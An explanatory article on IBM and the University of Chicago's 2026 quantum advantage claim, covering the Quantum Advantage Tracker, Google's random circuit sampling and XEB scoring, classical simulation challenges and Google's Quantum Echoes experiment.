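# IBM's 2026 quantum advantage claim and the argument over speed and verification

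## What was announced, and the terms needed to follow it

On 30 July 2026, IBM and researchers from the University of Chicago announced that a quantum computer had done a calculation that the leading simulation methods on classical (ordinary) computers could not reproduce in any practical time. They also said they could put a lower limit on how faithfully the machine had done it. Physicists say a quantum computer has achieved quantum advantage when it does a defined task that no available classical computer can do with comparable resources. They disagree about whether the definition should also require evidence that the output is right. The University of Chicago includes this requirement in *IBM, UChicago demonstrate ‘quantum advantage,’ outperforming traditional computers with a quantum computer*, which describes advantage as the point at which people can confirm that quantum computers have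 outperformed classical ones on "trusted computations".

According to IBM (2026), the calculation used 70 "logical qubits", 2,415 operations on pairs of qubits and 468 operations of a special kind called T gates. The machine took about 15 minutes. "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era," said Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research. The press release compares the machine with "leading classical simulation methods", which allows for the possibility that someone will find a better method. Gambetta went further and said the computation lay "beyond the practical reach of classical computers", which rules that possibility out. Bill Fefferman, a computer scientist, and his doctoral student Soumik Ghosh did the Chicago side of the work. Two companion papers, written with the companies Qedma and Algorithmiq, appeared the same day, and IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through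 trusted quantum computation* presents all three as demonstrations of advantage.

Press coverage continued into August, when TechSpot described a computation that "appears to be beyond the reach of classical machines". By then, researchers had begun responding with classical simulations. The July experiment arranged its qubits in an open line, so its circuit is called the July line circuit. In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, the technical paper behind the announcement, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) later replaced it with a ring circuit of 64 qubits and 314 T gates. Classical computers have since reproduced both. In *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) calculated the exact probability of every output published for the line. In *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage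 experiments*, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) generated new samples for the ring on eight graphics processors.

### Qubits, gates and samples

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit, and measuring it gives 0 or 1. Before the measurement, its state consists of two numbers called amplitudes, one for each result. The squared size of each amplitude is the probability of its result. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative or complex, so two contributions to the same result can cancel. Two qubits need four amplitudes, for the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11, and n qubits need 2ⁿ. A gate acts on one or two qubits and changes the amplitudes by a fixed rule. A circuit is a list of gates in order, and measuring the qubits at the end gives one string of n bits.

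In one example, two qubits start as 00. A Hadamard gate puts the first into an equal combination of 0 and 1, and a controlled-NOT gate then flips the second whenever the first is 1. This leaves an amplitude of 1/√2 on each of 00 and 11, and zero on 01 and 10. A final Hadamard gate on each qubit spreads the 00 part over all four strings with plus signs, and the 11 part over all four with minus signs on 01 and 10. The two parts cancel on 01 and 10, so measurement can give only 00 or 11.

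Adding a T gate to the first qubit, just before the final pair of Hadamards, makes the cancellation incomplete. A T gate leaves the amplitude unchanged where its qubit is 0 and multiplies it by e^(iπ/4), an eighth of a full turn in the complex plane, where its qubit is 1. The outcomes 00 and 11 then each have probability |1 + e^(iπ/4)|²/8 = (2 + √2)/8, while 01 and 10 each have probability (2 − √2)/8.

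| Output | Probability without the T gate | Probability with the T gate |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.5 | 0.427 |
| 01 | 0 | 0.073 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.073 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 0.427 |

The sampling task for this circuit is to produce strings with the probabilities in the last column. A thousand runs should give roughly 427 each of 00 and 11, and 73 each of 01 and 10. The task doesn't require reporting the probabilities, and no single string is the right answer. IBM and Chicago gave their machine the same kind of task on 70 qubits.

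If the T gate had come after the final Hadamards instead of before them, it would have rotated some amplitudes without changing their size, and the probabilities would have stayed at one half and zero. So the position of T gates in a circuit matters as well as their number.

### Why simulation can take exponential time

The most direct way to simulate a circuit is to store every amplitude and update the whole list at each gate. The memory and computation this takes grow as 2ⁿ, where n is the number of qubits. At eight bytes per amplitude, 30 qubits need about 9 gigabytes, which fits in a good laptop's memory. Seventy qubits need about 9 × 10²¹ bytes, or about a trillion times as much.

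A classical computer has a shortcut for simulating circuits made only of Clifford gates, a restricted set that includes the Hadamard gate, the controlled-NOT gate and the controlled-Z (CZ) gate that IBM and Chicago used to link their qubits. It can discard the amplitudes and keep a list of symmetries, which are operations that leave the state unchanged. In the example, before the last two Hadamards, flipping both qubits swaps 00 with 11 and changes nothing. Reversing the sign of the amplitude once for each qubit that is 1 also changes nothing, because 11 picks up two minus signs, which cancel. No other two-qubit state has both symmetries, so together they describe the state completely. For 70 qubits, the list has 70 entries, each 70 symbols long. Every Clifford gate turns one such list into another, so the simulation takes a fraction of a second.

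A T gate makes the list harder to track because it can turn one entry into a sum of two, and later T gates can split those again. Better methods slow this growth but don't stop it. Martiel and colleagues cite a conjecture that approximate simulation with t T gates needs on the order of 2^(0.228t) terms, or about 2⁷² for the 314 T gates of the ring circuit. This is why IBM and Chicago's task, doped Clifford sampling, is to build a large Clifford circuit, insert T gates, and sample from the result.

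Each of these exponential increases in computation applies to a particular method. A third method, tensor network contraction, computes a probability by multiplying many small arrays in a chosen order, and the amount of computation depends on the circuit's layout. Manabe and colleagues found a layout in the July line circuit for which the number of T gates made no difference to that amount. There is some theoretical support for the belief that no shortcut works in every case. Martiel and colleagues show that, if two conjectures in complexity theory hold, no efficient classical sampler exists for typical circuits of their family as the circuits grow. Their result does not set a minimum time for simulating a single circuit of 64 or 70 qubits. For a single circuit, "hard" means that the people who tried the known methods found them too slow, and the revised paper acknowledges that the time needed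 to simulate its own circuit will probably change as methods and hardware improve.

### Noise and fidelity

Real gates sometimes fail. When Martiel and colleagues simulated their processor's noise, they assumed that a CZ gate fails 0.18% of the time. If the 2,415 CZ gates in the July line circuit failed independently at that rate, all of them would work in about 1.3% of runs, before counting errors from idle qubits and measurement.

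Fidelity measures how close the state a machine produced is to the ideal state, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the probability that the produced state would pass a test that the ideal state always passes and that any state perfectly distinguishable from the ideal always fails. The formula is F = ⟨ψ|ρ|ψ⟩, where ψ is the ideal state and ρ is the actual one. In the two-qubit example, if a disturbance reverses the sign of the 11 amplitude halfway through one run in ten, the fidelity is 0.9, because the disturbed state is perfectly distinguishable from the intended one.

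IBM and Chicago raised their fidelity with checks, which are measurements on extra qubits that reveal some errors without disturbing the computation. They kept only the runs in which no check detected an error, a step called post-selection. This left 2,051 runs for the July line circuit. The team derived a fidelity of at least 0.284, at 95% confidence, from measurements on the Clifford part of that circuit.

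The press release uses the term "logical qubits", which usually means qubits that are each spread over several physical ones so that a computer can find and repair errors. The July experiment used 97 physical qubits, 70 for data and 27 for checks. The researchers discarded faulty runs, a step called post-selection, and did not repair any errors. IBM called the experiment a demonstration of error correction, but Martiel and colleagues more accurately describe it as error detection. They say the method cannot scale indefinitely because it relies on post-selection.

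### Hard to simulate, hard to check

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, for example, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors together. Sampling has no such check, and the outputs can't be verified by counting how often each string appears and comparing the counts with theory, because the 70-qubit circuit has about 1.2 × 10²¹ possible outputs and the experiment returned only 2,051 of them.

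Even in large numbers, the strings alone are not much use for judging whether a circuit ran correctly. If the two-qubit circuit runs without its T gate and the sign error occurs in 14.6% of runs, the outputs have probabilities 0.427, 0.073, 0.073 and 0.427. These are exactly the probabilities for the circuit with the T gate and no errors, so someone who has only the strings cannot tell which of the two produced them. Judging the strings requires knowing what probabilities the circuit should give, and for a general circuit the way to find out is to simulate it.

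Quantum advantage claims face a central difficulty, which Qiu and colleagues describe as two conflicting requirements. No classical method should be able to do the task, yet the people running the experiment need some way to prove that their machine did it. If a circuit is too hard to simulate, nobody can check its output by simulation. This problem has existed since Google's first experiment in 2019 with random circuit sampling, the task of sampling the output of circuits made of randomly chosen gates, and it has grown as the machines have become larger. Google's experiment used 53 qubits. By December 2024 a Chinese processor was running circuits of 83, according to The Quantum Insider's *Chinese Researchers Say Latest Zuchongzhi 3.0 Experimental Run Matches Willow’s Performance* (2024).

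Such experiments estimate the fidelity of their hardest circuits by extrapolating from smaller or simpler circuits that a classical computer can still handle. IBM calls the result a "proxy of a proxy", which is a reasonable objection because noise may act differently in the larger circuit. Other researchers build circuits around an answer they know in advance. IBM and Chicago use a fidelity certificate, a statistical lower bound on fidelity that they obtain without simulating the hard circuit, though it depends on assumptions about the noise in the device.

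### The Quantum Advantage Tracker

Researchers have often used classical computers to challenge claims of quantum advantage. In *Quantum Advantage*, Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues (2026) review experiments by IBM, Google and the quantum computer maker D-Wave that others had simulated, or tried to simulate, with tensor networks. Since November 2025, many of these exchanges have taken place on a public website, the Quantum Advantage Tracker. According to Algorithmiq, a quantum software company and founding contributor, the tracker was unveiled on 12 November at IBM's developer conference in Atlanta. The other founding contributors were IBM, researchers at the Flatiron Institute in New York and the start-up BlueQubit.

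At the launch, IBM argued that nobody had achieved advantage yet, because no experiment had combined rigorous validation with a demonstrable lead over classical methods. The Quantum Insider's *IBM Reveals New Quantum Processors, Software and Algorithm Advances* (2025) reported that IBM expected the wider community to confirm the first cases by the end of 2026. In its July announcement, IBM claimed to have met a standard it had helped to write. *A Framework for Quantum Advantage* (Lanes, Beji and colleagues, 2025), which Gambetta co-wrote, had set out the criteria five months before the tracker opened.

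The tracker sorts problems into three categories according to how one can trust the result:

- **Observable estimation.** The quantum computer estimates the average value of some measured quantity. The Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Advantage trackers* page asks for mathematically provable confidence intervals, though an entry from IBM, Algorithmiq and the Flatiron Institute for a 49-qubit circuit gives a value of 0.649 and "N/A" for both bounds.
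- **Variational problems.** The computer proposes an approximate solution, for instance to the question of the lowest energy a molecule can have. No trial state can have an energy below the true minimum, so of two proposals the lower is the better, even when nobody knows the exact answer.
- **Classically verifiable problems.** A classical computer can check the output efficiently, without simulating the whole quantum process.

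Anyone can challenge an entry. Under the rules in the Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Submit your quantum advantage candidate*, a challenger opens an issue on the code-sharing site GitHub, describes the method and the main result in at least a page, and states the hardware used and the running time. Independent reviewers assess the submission, and the discussion is public. An entry can be an active candidate, which still seems to challenge the best classical methods, or a baseline kept for reference. If a classical method closes the gap with an active candidate, the reviewers can reclassify the candidate as superseded.

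One example on the Quantum Advantage Tracker is a 49-qubit peaked circuit, meaning that its designers gave one known output string an unusually high probability, so finding that string proves success. The tracker lists 633 seconds on an IBM quantum processor plus 197 seconds of classical processing. BlueQubit's classical method took 2,400 seconds on one graphics processor, and a second classical method, from IBM's own researchers, took 38 seconds. According to IBM's *Quantum Advantage Tracker* article, the second method arrived within days of the quantum result. IBM has a large stake in the tracker, but the site does record results unfavorable to IBM's hardware.

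The doped Clifford circuits went through the same process, as entry 228 for the July line circuit, 245 for the ring circuit and 264 for the revised ring circuit that followed. The main events up to December 2026 were these:

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Google samples a 53-qubit random circuit in 200 seconds, against a classical estimate of 10,000 years | Qiu and colleagues |
| June 2023 | IBM publishes a 127-qubit simulation of spin dynamics, which classical methods later reproduce | Qiu and colleagues |
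| December 2024 | Google, with its Willow processor, and a Chinese team, with Zuchongzhi 3.0, report larger random circuits | The Quantum Insider |
| June 2025 | Lanes and colleagues propose criteria for advantage | *A Framework for Quantum Advantage* |
| October 2025 | BlueQubit solves a peaked circuit in about two hours on a Quantinuum machine and extrapolates 3.2 million years for its classical method | IBM |
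| 12 November 2025 | The Quantum Advantage Tracker opens | Algorithmiq |
| February 2026 | New classical methods solve BlueQubit's peaked circuits in times from an hour down to seconds | IBM |
| 30 July 2026 | IBM and the University of Chicago announce the July line circuit | IBM |
| August 2026 | Manabe, Gu and Pan compute the probabilities of all its published outputs in 37.3 minutes on 256 graphics processors | Manabe and colleagues |
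| August to November 2026 | IBM and Chicago replace it with the ring circuit | Martiel and colleagues |
| November 2026 | Qiu and colleagues report sampling the ring circuit in 864 seconds on eight graphics processors; the quantum computer took 870 | Qiu and colleagues |
| By the end of November 2026 | IBM and Chicago post the revised ring circuit, within a week of that classical submission | Qiu and colleagues |

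## Google's random circuit sampling and the case for classical runtime as the test

Google made the first claim of quantum advantage in October 2019, and its argument was about running time. The task should be precisely defined and as hard as possible for classical computers, and the gap should be so wide that mistakes in estimating it don't matter. If a supercomputer is estimated to need 10,000 years for something a quantum computer does in minutes, and that estimate is a thousand times too high, the supercomputer still needs ten years. On this view, the answer doesn't have to be useful or possible for others to check without much computation. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (LaRose, 2024) also defines advantage by speed alone, "irrespective of the utility of the problem". Google has since looked for checkable answers too, in an experiment called Quantum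 Echoes, but random circuit sampling (RCS) remains the main test of the runtime view.

Google's *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (2019) lists the conditions for quantum supremacy, an older term for quantum advantage. The task needs a mathematical definition, which rules out "simulate a glass of water". The machine must be programmable, which rules out many physics experiments that measure things nobody can compute. The gap in running time between quantum and classical computers must also grow with the size of the problem, until a supercomputer can't do the task with any known algorithm.

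Random circuits meet these conditions because they have no pattern for a classical algorithm to exploit. They also test the whole machine, because the benchmark fails if a single component isn't good enough, according to *Quantum Supremacy Using a Programmable Superconducting Processor*, Google's announcement of the result (Martinis and Boixo, 2019). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reviewed Google's paper for the journal *Nature*. In *Quantum supremacy*, a blog post from the week of the announcement, he wrote that a fast classical algorithm for random circuits would surprise him more than one for factoring large numbers.

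Complexity theory supports this belief, within limits that Google's supplement acknowledges. If a classical computer could efficiently sample from the exact output of certain families of random circuits, the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes, would collapse to its third level, which computer scientists consider extremely unlikely. Like the proof for IBM and Chicago's circuits, these results set no minimum running time for a circuit of a given size. They also apply to perfect or nearly perfect samplers, and Google's machine was far from perfect.

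The supplement therefore adds a theorem about noisy output. It covers a machine that samples from the ideal distribution with probability F and otherwise returns a uniformly random string. A fast classical sampler for this mixture would also give a fast way to estimate the ideal circuit's output probabilities, with help from an all-powerful but untrusted adviser. Google concludes that noise reduces the classical runtime only in proportion to F. At a fidelity of 0.002, the task would be about 500 times easier than the perfect version, a small reduction when the runtime is exponential. The theorem holds only for this simple kind of noise.

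### How the score works

In each cycle of a random circuit, the machine applies a randomly chosen gate to every qubit and then a two-qubit gate to many pairs of neighbors. The gates stay the same from run to run. Interference makes some output strings more likely than others. In a large random circuit, the share of strings whose probability exceeds x times the average is about e^(−x), so about 37% of strings are more likely than average and about 5% are more than three times as likely.

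Linear cross-entropy benchmarking (XEB) measures whether a machine favors the likely strings:

1. Run the circuit N times and record the strings x₁ to x_N.
2. On a classical computer, calculate the probability p(x) that the ideal circuit gives to each recorded string.
3. Average these probabilities, multiply by 2ⁿ and subtract 1.

As a formula, the score is F_XEB = 2ⁿ × mean[p(xᵢ)] − 1.

Random guessing picks each of the 2ⁿ strings equally often. The ideal probabilities of all the strings add up to 1, so their average over the guesses is 1/2ⁿ and the score is 0. A perfect machine picks each string x with its ideal probability p(x), so likely strings count for more and the average becomes the sum of p(x)² over all strings. For a large random circuit, this sum is about 2/2ⁿ, which gives a score of about 1.

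A noisy machine scores between 0 and 1. Suppose that a run with no errors yields an ideal sample, and that any error makes the output unrelated to the ideal probabilities. The error-free runs then score 1 on average and the others 0, so the overall score equals the fraction of runs without errors. Physicists therefore treat the score as an estimate of fidelity. Google tested the assumption about errors by inserting one error into simulated circuits of 16, 20 and 24 qubits. The typical score fell to about 1/√(2ⁿ) for n qubits, or 0.004 for 16 qubits and 0.0002 for 24.

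A high XEB score does not prove that a machine is sampling correctly. In the earlier two-qubit circuit with a T gate, the outputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 have probabilities 0.427, 0.073, 0.073 and 0.427. A perfect machine scores 4 × 0.375 − 1 = 0.5, which is less than 1 because these probabilities are less spread out than those of a large random circuit. A program that prints 00 every time scores higher, at 4 × 0.427 − 1 = 0.71, because XEB depends on how likely the strings are, whether or not they appear in the right proportions.

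### Sycamore's score of 0.002

The 2019 experiment used 53 qubits of Google's Sycamore processor. The hardest circuits had 20 cycles, with 1,113 single-qubit gates and 430 two-qubit gates. Google estimated the score at 0.00224, with an uncertainty of 0.00021, which means about 99.8% of the output was uniform noise.

Detecting so weak a signal takes many samples. For random guesses, 2⁵³ times the ideal probability averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1. For Sycamore's strings the average was 1.00224, which gives a score, F, of 0.00224. The standard error of an average over N strings is about 1/√N, so a million strings determine the score only to within 0.001, almost half its value. The standard error equals the score when N is 1/F², or about 200,000. A result five standard errors above zero takes 25 times as many strings, about five million. Google collected three million strings from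 each of ten circuits, which reduced the statistical error to 0.00018. Sycamore produced a million strings in 200 seconds.

Google extrapolated the score for its hardest circuits from easier ones. It drew a line across the chip that 35 of the 430 two-qubit gates crossed. "Elided" circuits left out the earliest 22 of these gates, which made simulation feasible. "Patch" circuits left out all 35, so a classical computer could simulate the two halves separately and multiply their scores. On up to 38 qubits, where Google could also simulate the full circuits, the elided circuits scored 1.01 times as high as the full ones on average, with a spread of 5%. The patch circuits typically scored within 5% of the full ones. The product of the measured success rates of all the individual gates and readouts predicted the patch scores to within 10 to 20%.

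For Sycamore's real fidelity to be far lower, some fault would have to appear only when the 22 omitted gates, about 5% of the total, were included. That seems unlikely, but nobody had directly checked the hardest circuits. Aaronson called Google's assumption "totally plausible", but his biggest complaint as a reviewer was the lack of direct verification. In response, Google added a paragraph on the largest circuits it had checked directly, which had 53 qubits and a simplified arrangement of gates. Two years later, Kalachev, Panteleev and Yung wrote in *Multi-Tensor Contraction for XEB Verification of Quantum Circuits* (2021) that direct verification of Sycamore's random circuits had still reached only 10 cycles.

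Google also put its strings online so that others could check them if classical methods improved. A runtime claim can be checked directly only as classical computers catch up, which is also when the advantage disappears. The mathematician Greg Kuperberg, whom Aaronson quotes, thought that an experiment that takes days to confirm on the world's fastest supercomputer was about as convincing as a larger one that nobody can confirm.

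### The 10,000-year estimate and IBM's reply

Google's estimate assumed that the simulator would save memory by cutting the chip in two and replacing each gate that crosses the cut with a sum of four terms, each of which acts on the two halves separately. With 35 such gates, there are up to 4³⁵, or about 10²¹, combinations to add up. Adding only a fraction F of them produces samples with a fidelity of about F, so the simulator can match a noisy machine with less computation. Google estimated that a million processor cores would take 5,000 years to produce the samples at a fidelity of 0.001. Doubling the fidelity to 0.002 doubles the time, which gives the 10,000 years in the announcement.

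A draft of Google's paper had leaked, so IBM was able to object two days before that announcement. Its researchers wrote in a blog post that "the goal has not been met", Hackett (2019) reported in *IBM Disputes Google's Leaked 'Quantum Supremacy' Claim*. Jay Gambetta, who announced IBM's own claim in July 2026, co-wrote the post, according to Physics World's *Is Google's quantum supremacy not so supreme after all*.

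IBM made its technical case in *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits* (Pednault, Gunnels and colleagues, 2019). Google had assumed that nobody could store all 2⁵³ amplitudes because they wouldn't fit in any supercomputer's working memory. IBM proposed to keep them on disk. At eight bytes each, they would take up 64 pebibytes (about 72 million gigabytes), and Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer, had 250 pebibytes of disk space. Pednault and colleagues estimated that Summit could calculate every amplitude in 2.55 days, spending about three quarters of that time moving data to and from the disks. Adding cycles to the circuit would barely strengthen Google's claim, since Summit could still simulate 36 cycles in less than a week.

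The new estimate was about 1.4 million times lower than Google's. IBM hadn't run the simulation, though, and LaRose wrote five years later that nobody had. Aaronson saw little reason to doubt the analysis, but he denied that it refuted Google's claim, because three minutes was still about 1,200 times faster than two and a half days. By his count, the quantum computer also used 40 billion times fewer elementary operations. IBM's method was limited by storage too, since 55 qubits would overflow Summit's disks and 70 would take enough Summits to fill a city. The review *Superconducting Qubits* (2019) put Sycamore's lead at three to nine orders of magnitude, depending on the assumptions about the classical computer.

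Sycamore's advantage of three orders of magnitude did not last. In February 2020, another group found much better orders for tensor network contraction and estimated that Summit could match Sycamore's output in 195 days, without the enormous disk storage IBM's method needed. A second group began to exploit Sycamore's low fidelity by asking which circuits a classical computer could simulate if it only had to match that fidelity. By 2024, LaRose listed the experiment as refuted, a word he reserves for cases where a classical computer has actually done the simulation faster than the quantum computer did.

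The strongest objection to runtime as a test is that an estimate covers only the algorithms people know about. Within days, the simple idea of using disk storage showed that Google's estimate was too high by a factor of more than a million. Aaronson replied that quantum advantage was like eradicating measles, which people can achieve, lose and achieve again, rather than a single event like the moon landing. All the classical methods he knew of were refined forms of brute force, and he expected another 10 to 30 qubits to defeat even a much better attack than IBM's.

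### Larger circuits, from 2021 to 2026

Later experiments used more qubits. A Chinese team's *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (2021) reported 56 qubits on a chip called Zuchongzhi and estimated that the classical simulation would take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as Sycamore's. Google then ran 67 qubits for 32 cycles and 70 qubits for 24 cycles on newer versions of Sycamore, and reported the runs in *Phase transition in Random Circuit Sampling* (Morvan, Villalonga and colleagues), a 2023 preprint that *Nature* published in 2024. LaRose listed both as unrefuted. In December 2024, Google reported a larger circuit on its Willow chip.

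The classical estimates in such announcements are hard to compare because each team makes its own assumptions about memory and hardware. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied one formula to most of the major experiments, though not to Willow. The team searched for the tensor network contraction that requires the least computation to give one output probability, assumed that each sample needs about ten of these contractions, and multiplied the total by the fidelity. The times below are for a million samples on Frontier, an American supercomputer, with unlimited memory.

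| Processor | Qubits | Cycles | Fidelity | Estimated time on Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycamore (2019) | 53 | 20 | 0.002 | 11 days |
| Zuchongzhi 2.0 | 56 | 20 | 0.0006 | 37 days |
| Zuchongzhi 2.1 | 60 | 24 | 0.0003 | 1.3 years |
| Sycamore | 70 | 24 | 0.002 | 1,200 years |
| Sycamore | 67 | 32 | 0.001 | 1,300 years |
| Zuchongzhi 3.0 | 83 | 32 | 0.00025 | 170 million years |
| Quantinuum H2 | 56 | 20 | 0.17 | 57 years |
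| Quantinuum Helios | 98 | 26 | 0.045 | 200 trillion years |
| IBM Nighthawk r2 | 78 | 40 | 0.00018 | 2.7 million years |

The 2019 entry gives a rough idea of how far off the other estimates might be. The formula gives 11 days for a task that a classical computer has since done in less than the 200 seconds Sycamore took. Unless that computer was more powerful than Frontier, that estimate is at least 4,700 times too high. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, Google's 67- and 70-qubit circuits would take Frontier about three months, the Nighthawk circuit nearly 600 years and the Helios circuit about 40 billion years.

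The true factor could be larger or smaller for bigger circuits. The formula leaves out methods that reuse work between samples, which would lower the times, but it also assumes memory that doesn't exist. When Sedrakyan and colleagues limited the Nighthawk simulation to Frontier's actual memory, they found that the fastest method would take 290 million years. The margin for the largest circuits is therefore wide enough to support the runtime argument, since an improvement as large as the one that overtook Sycamore would not be enough to overtake Helios.

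Helios stands out for its fidelity as well as its size. Quantinuum's machines hold charged atoms in traps and can link any two qubits, whereas the superconducting chips link only neighbors. Links between distant qubits make a circuit harder to simulate at a given depth, and Helios's fidelity of 0.045 makes its output much easier to tell from noise. By the 1/F² rule, detecting the signal takes about 500 strings on Helios, compared with 200,000 on Sycamore.

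Sedrakyan and most of his colleagues on the Nighthawk experiment work at BlueQubit, the start-up that helped found the Quantum Advantage Tracker. They used a 120-qubit IBM processor through the company's standard cloud service, with no special calibration. The processor took 22 seconds to produce a million strings from the 40-cycle circuit, and the whole experiment used about nine minutes of processor time.

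The team could not score these strings, since computing a single ideal probability would take Frontier about 1,500 years, so they estimated the fidelity in two other ways. They divided the chip into three or four patches, as Google had done with two. They also used mirror benchmarking, which needs no simulation because it runs a circuit forward and then in reverse and counts how often the starting string comes back. The two methods agreed at every depth they tested from 20 to 40 cycles, with the fidelity falling by about 18% per cycle. This is better evidence than Google had in 2019, because the methods have different weaknesses. The patch method misses errors on the links between patches, and mirror benchmarking can miss errors that cancel on the way back, which the team randomized the gates to suppress.

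However, the million strings themselves provide almost no evidence that the circuit worked. At a fidelity of 0.00018, the standard error of 0.001 is more than five times the expected score. Even someone who knew every ideal probability could not reliably tell the strings from random guesses. The team collected another million in a repeat run, but a result five standard errors above zero would require about 770 million strings. At the same speed, the processor could produce that many in under five hours.

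Noise also limits how far larger circuits can help. Each additional cycle made the Nighthawk circuit harder to simulate, up to 36 cycles. By then the computation needed to calculate a probability had almost stopped growing, because it depended mainly on the number of qubits, but the fidelity kept falling. Since a classical computer only has to match that fidelity, the estimated classical runtime dropped from 4.2 million years at 36 cycles to 2.7 million at 40. Sedrakyan and colleagues also cite proofs that a classical computer can efficiently sample from random circuits under certain models of noise. Aaronson's remedy of adding qubits therefore works only if gate errors fall too.

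### High scores without faithful sampling

The program that always prints 00 has no easy counterpart on a large chip, because finding even one unusually likely string is hard for a classical computer. In 2019, Aaronson and his student Sam Gunn gave a more general reason to trust XEB. They showed that anyone who could achieve a good score in much less than 2ⁿ steps could, equally fast, estimate a random circuit's output probabilities slightly better than by guessing 1/2ⁿ every time. Nobody knew how to make such estimates that quickly, and Aaronson noted that nobody had yet proposed an attack on the score itself.

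Researchers have since found a way to get the score without doing the sampling. They split the qubits into two groups, delete the gates that join them, sample each group separately, and combine the results. Simulating each group takes much less computation than simulating the whole circuit, and the combined strings still slightly favor likely outputs. According to Sedrakyan and colleagues, an earlier version of this attack scored about 0.024 on circuits with Sycamore's layout and CZ gates, ten times Sycamore's own score. But Sycamore used a different two-qubit gate, and against that gate the attack reached only 8% of the experimental score. Aaronson reports that Google chose its gate to make simulation harder, because with some methods each one multiplies the computation required by four, while a CZ gate only doubles it.

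The Nighthawk circuits do use CZ gates, so Sedrakyan and colleagues measured how well the attack would work on them. The versions that need the least computation simulate one or two qubits and guess the rest, and their scores were indistinguishable from zero. The most successful version cut off a single qubit at a corner of the chip. It scored slightly higher than the experiment at 36 cycles and about 60% as high at 40. This version isn't a practical shortcut because the spoofer still has to sample the other 77 qubits exactly, which takes about 3,000 times as much computation as the simulation in the table.

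Defenders of RCS can reply that such strings don't complete the task, which is to sample from the whole circuit at a stated fidelity. If strings from two separate halves of the circuit matched Nighthawk's score, their fidelity would be only about 10⁻⁸. This is a fair answer, but defenders who give it concede that a good score doesn't prove good fidelity, so anyone who relies on the score must also know something about the machine that produced it.

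Noise can cause the same problem without any cheating. Every error on the chip weakens correlations across the whole chip, but only errors in or around a small group of qubits weaken the correlations within that group. If the noise is strong enough, correlations within small groups dominate the score, and it stops measuring the fidelity of the full circuit. This change is the phase transition in the title of the paper by Morvan and colleagues. Experimenters using RCS therefore have to show both that their noise is below the transition and that their circuit is too large to simulate.

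## The case for answers that others can check

Nobody can score the output of the largest random circuits, and even a good score wouldn't prove that the machine had sampled correctly. Many researchers therefore want a quantum advantage experiment to produce an answer that someone else can check. Some want a classical computer to be able to confirm the answer quickly, as it can with factoring. Others accept an answer that only a second quantum computer can check, by repeating the measurement and getting the same number. Google's Quantum Echoes experiment of October 2025 relies on this kind of repetition. Peaked circuits allow a classical check because a circuit's designer already knows the answer hidden in it.

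### Running a circuit forward and backward

Quantum Echoes measures how a small disturbance spreads through a circuit. Abanin, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics*, ran it on Google's Willow processor, which had 103 working qubits. *Nature* published the paper that October under a slightly different title. The basic procedure has five steps:

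1. Set every qubit to 0 and run a random circuit, U.
2. Flip one qubit.
3. Run U backward, using the inverse of each gate in reverse order.
4. Measure a different qubit, counting 0 as +1 and 1 as −1.
5. Repeat many times and average the results.

Without the flip, the backward run undoes the forward run and the average is exactly 1. With the flip, the average stays at 1 only if the disturbance hasn't reached the measured qubit. Otherwise it falls between −1 and 1, at a value that depends on U. Physicists call this average an out-of-time-order correlator (OTOC). For a second-order OTOC, the machine runs forward and backward twice, and between the two rounds it reverses the sign of the amplitude of every state in which the measured qubit is 1. The general formula is ⟨(B(t)M)^(2k)⟩, where k is the order, M is the measured quantity, B is the flip, and B(t) = U†BU is the flip placed between a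 forward and a backward run.

A two-qubit circuit shows why the result is sensitive to small changes in the gates. Its forward step, U, applies a Hadamard gate to the first qubit, then a gate that rotates the amplitude of 11 by an angle θ. The second qubit starts at 0, so this rotation does nothing. Flipping the second qubit before running U in reverse makes the reverse rotation take effect, so the first qubit doesn't quite return to its starting state. The average measured on the first qubit is then cos θ. A second round makes it cos 2θ, which doubles the effect of a small change in θ on the angle. Any accurate quantum computer that runs this circuit should get the same average.

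A large chip with random gates has no formula as simple as cos 2θ. The effect of the flip becomes a sum of enormously many Pauli strings, which are patterns of bit flips and sign flips across the qubits, each with a positive or negative coefficient. In a first-order OTOC, each string pairs only with itself, so its coefficient is squared. Squares can't be negative, so a classical program can treat them as probabilities and estimate the total from a random selection, a technique called Monte Carlo. In a second-order OTOC, sets of four different strings also contribute, and the products of their coefficients can have either sign. The positive and negative terms largely cancel, so a random selection gives a poor estimate of what is left.

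Abanin and colleagues tested this explanation on 40-qubit circuits, which they could still simulate exactly. For the first-order OTOC, the values from the quantum processor and from a Monte Carlo program both had a correlation of about 0.98 with the exact ones. The team then isolated the part of the second-order OTOC that comes from sets of different strings by inserting random flips that scrambled the signs and measuring how much the result changed. For this part, the processor's correlation was about 0.97 and the Monte Carlo program's was 0.59.

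The hardest circuits used 65 qubits and 23 cycles, with a flip on three qubits at once. Willow took 2.1 hours to measure each one. Google estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need 3.2 years, or about 13,000 times as long, using tensor network contraction. The company's researchers spent about ten person-years looking for a better method and tested nine classical algorithms, according to Google's own account, *A verifiable quantum advantage* (Mi and Kechedzhi, 2025).

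A factor of 13,000 is small by the standards of this field. IBM's disk-storage proposal cut the 2019 Sycamore estimate more than a millionfold, and an improvement of that size would make a classical computer much faster than Willow on this task. Google also ran random circuits on Willow that it estimated would take Frontier 10²⁵ years. It gave up most of that margin to get a reproducible number, because an OTOC has to be large enough to measure. Deeper circuits would have been harder to simulate, but the team stopped adding cycles when the average signal was about to fall below 0.01.

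### What Google meant by "verifiable"

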